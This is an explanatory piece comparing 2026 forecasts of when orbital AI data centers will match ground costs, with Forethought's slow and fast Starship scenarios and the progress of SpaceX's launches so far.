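| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | January 2026 | Orbit is the cheapest place for AI by January 2029 at the latest |
| Musk | February 2026 | A few hundred gigawatts launched each year by about 2031 |
| Forethought | May 2026 | Competitive costs in three to five years if Starship stays on schedule; no meaningful share of compute before 2030 |
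| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | Equal costs in the late 2030s |
| Bain | 2026 | Growth begins in the early 2030s; costs could favor orbit by the mid-2030s |
| BCG | 2026 | Orbit still costs about 1.5 times as much in a decade but has 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040 |

Nishball, Myana, Holbrook and several colleagues (2026), who made the SemiAnalysis forecast in *To Boldly Go*, add that orbital data centers could start to be viable before their costs fall to those on the ground. BCG agrees, because some customers would pay extra. A government might want to process tax or health records without sending them through another country, and satellites that photograph Earth could have their images analyzed in orbit. BCG also includes work that can wait, such as translating a large set of documents, but it is harder to see why those customers would pay 50% more.

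Forethought suggests that SpaceX might start early and accept losses at first to establish itself while it has no serious competitor in cheap heavy launches. The Space Review quotes a warning in SpaceX's prospectus that any delay in Starship would delay or limit the company's growth plans.

Forethought also describes a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, Starship becomes rapidly reusable in mid-2030. In 2031, SpaceX has 18 ships that each fly every six days, making 1,095 flights that year and carrying about 4 gigawatts into orbit. In the fast one, SpaceX begins deploying its newest Starlink satellites in 2026, achieves rapid reuse in 2027 and has at least 48 ships by early 2028. It makes more than 10,000 flights that year, and up to 100 gigawatts operate in orbit by the end of 2030.

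SpaceX has met the first condition of the fast future, since Flights 14 and 15 both delivered those satellites, but the second is much harder. SpaceX has also missed past targets. In November 2024 the manager of its Texas site hoped to catch a ship within six months and to launch up to 25 times in 2025. The catch took two years, and SpaceX launched five times in 2025 and has launched four times so far in 2026. A date nearer the slow future seems more likely, although a few quick reflights in 2027 would be a good reason to expect an earlier one.

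There is reportedly a bet on whether orbit will have 1 percent of the world's AI compute by 2028. If the world has about 100 gigawatts by then, 1 percent would be one gigawatt. Launching that much would take about 140 flights of today's Starship if the satellites are as light as SpaceX's target, or 440 with Forethought's cautious version of the satellites. SpaceX does not plan to launch its first AI satellites until 2027.
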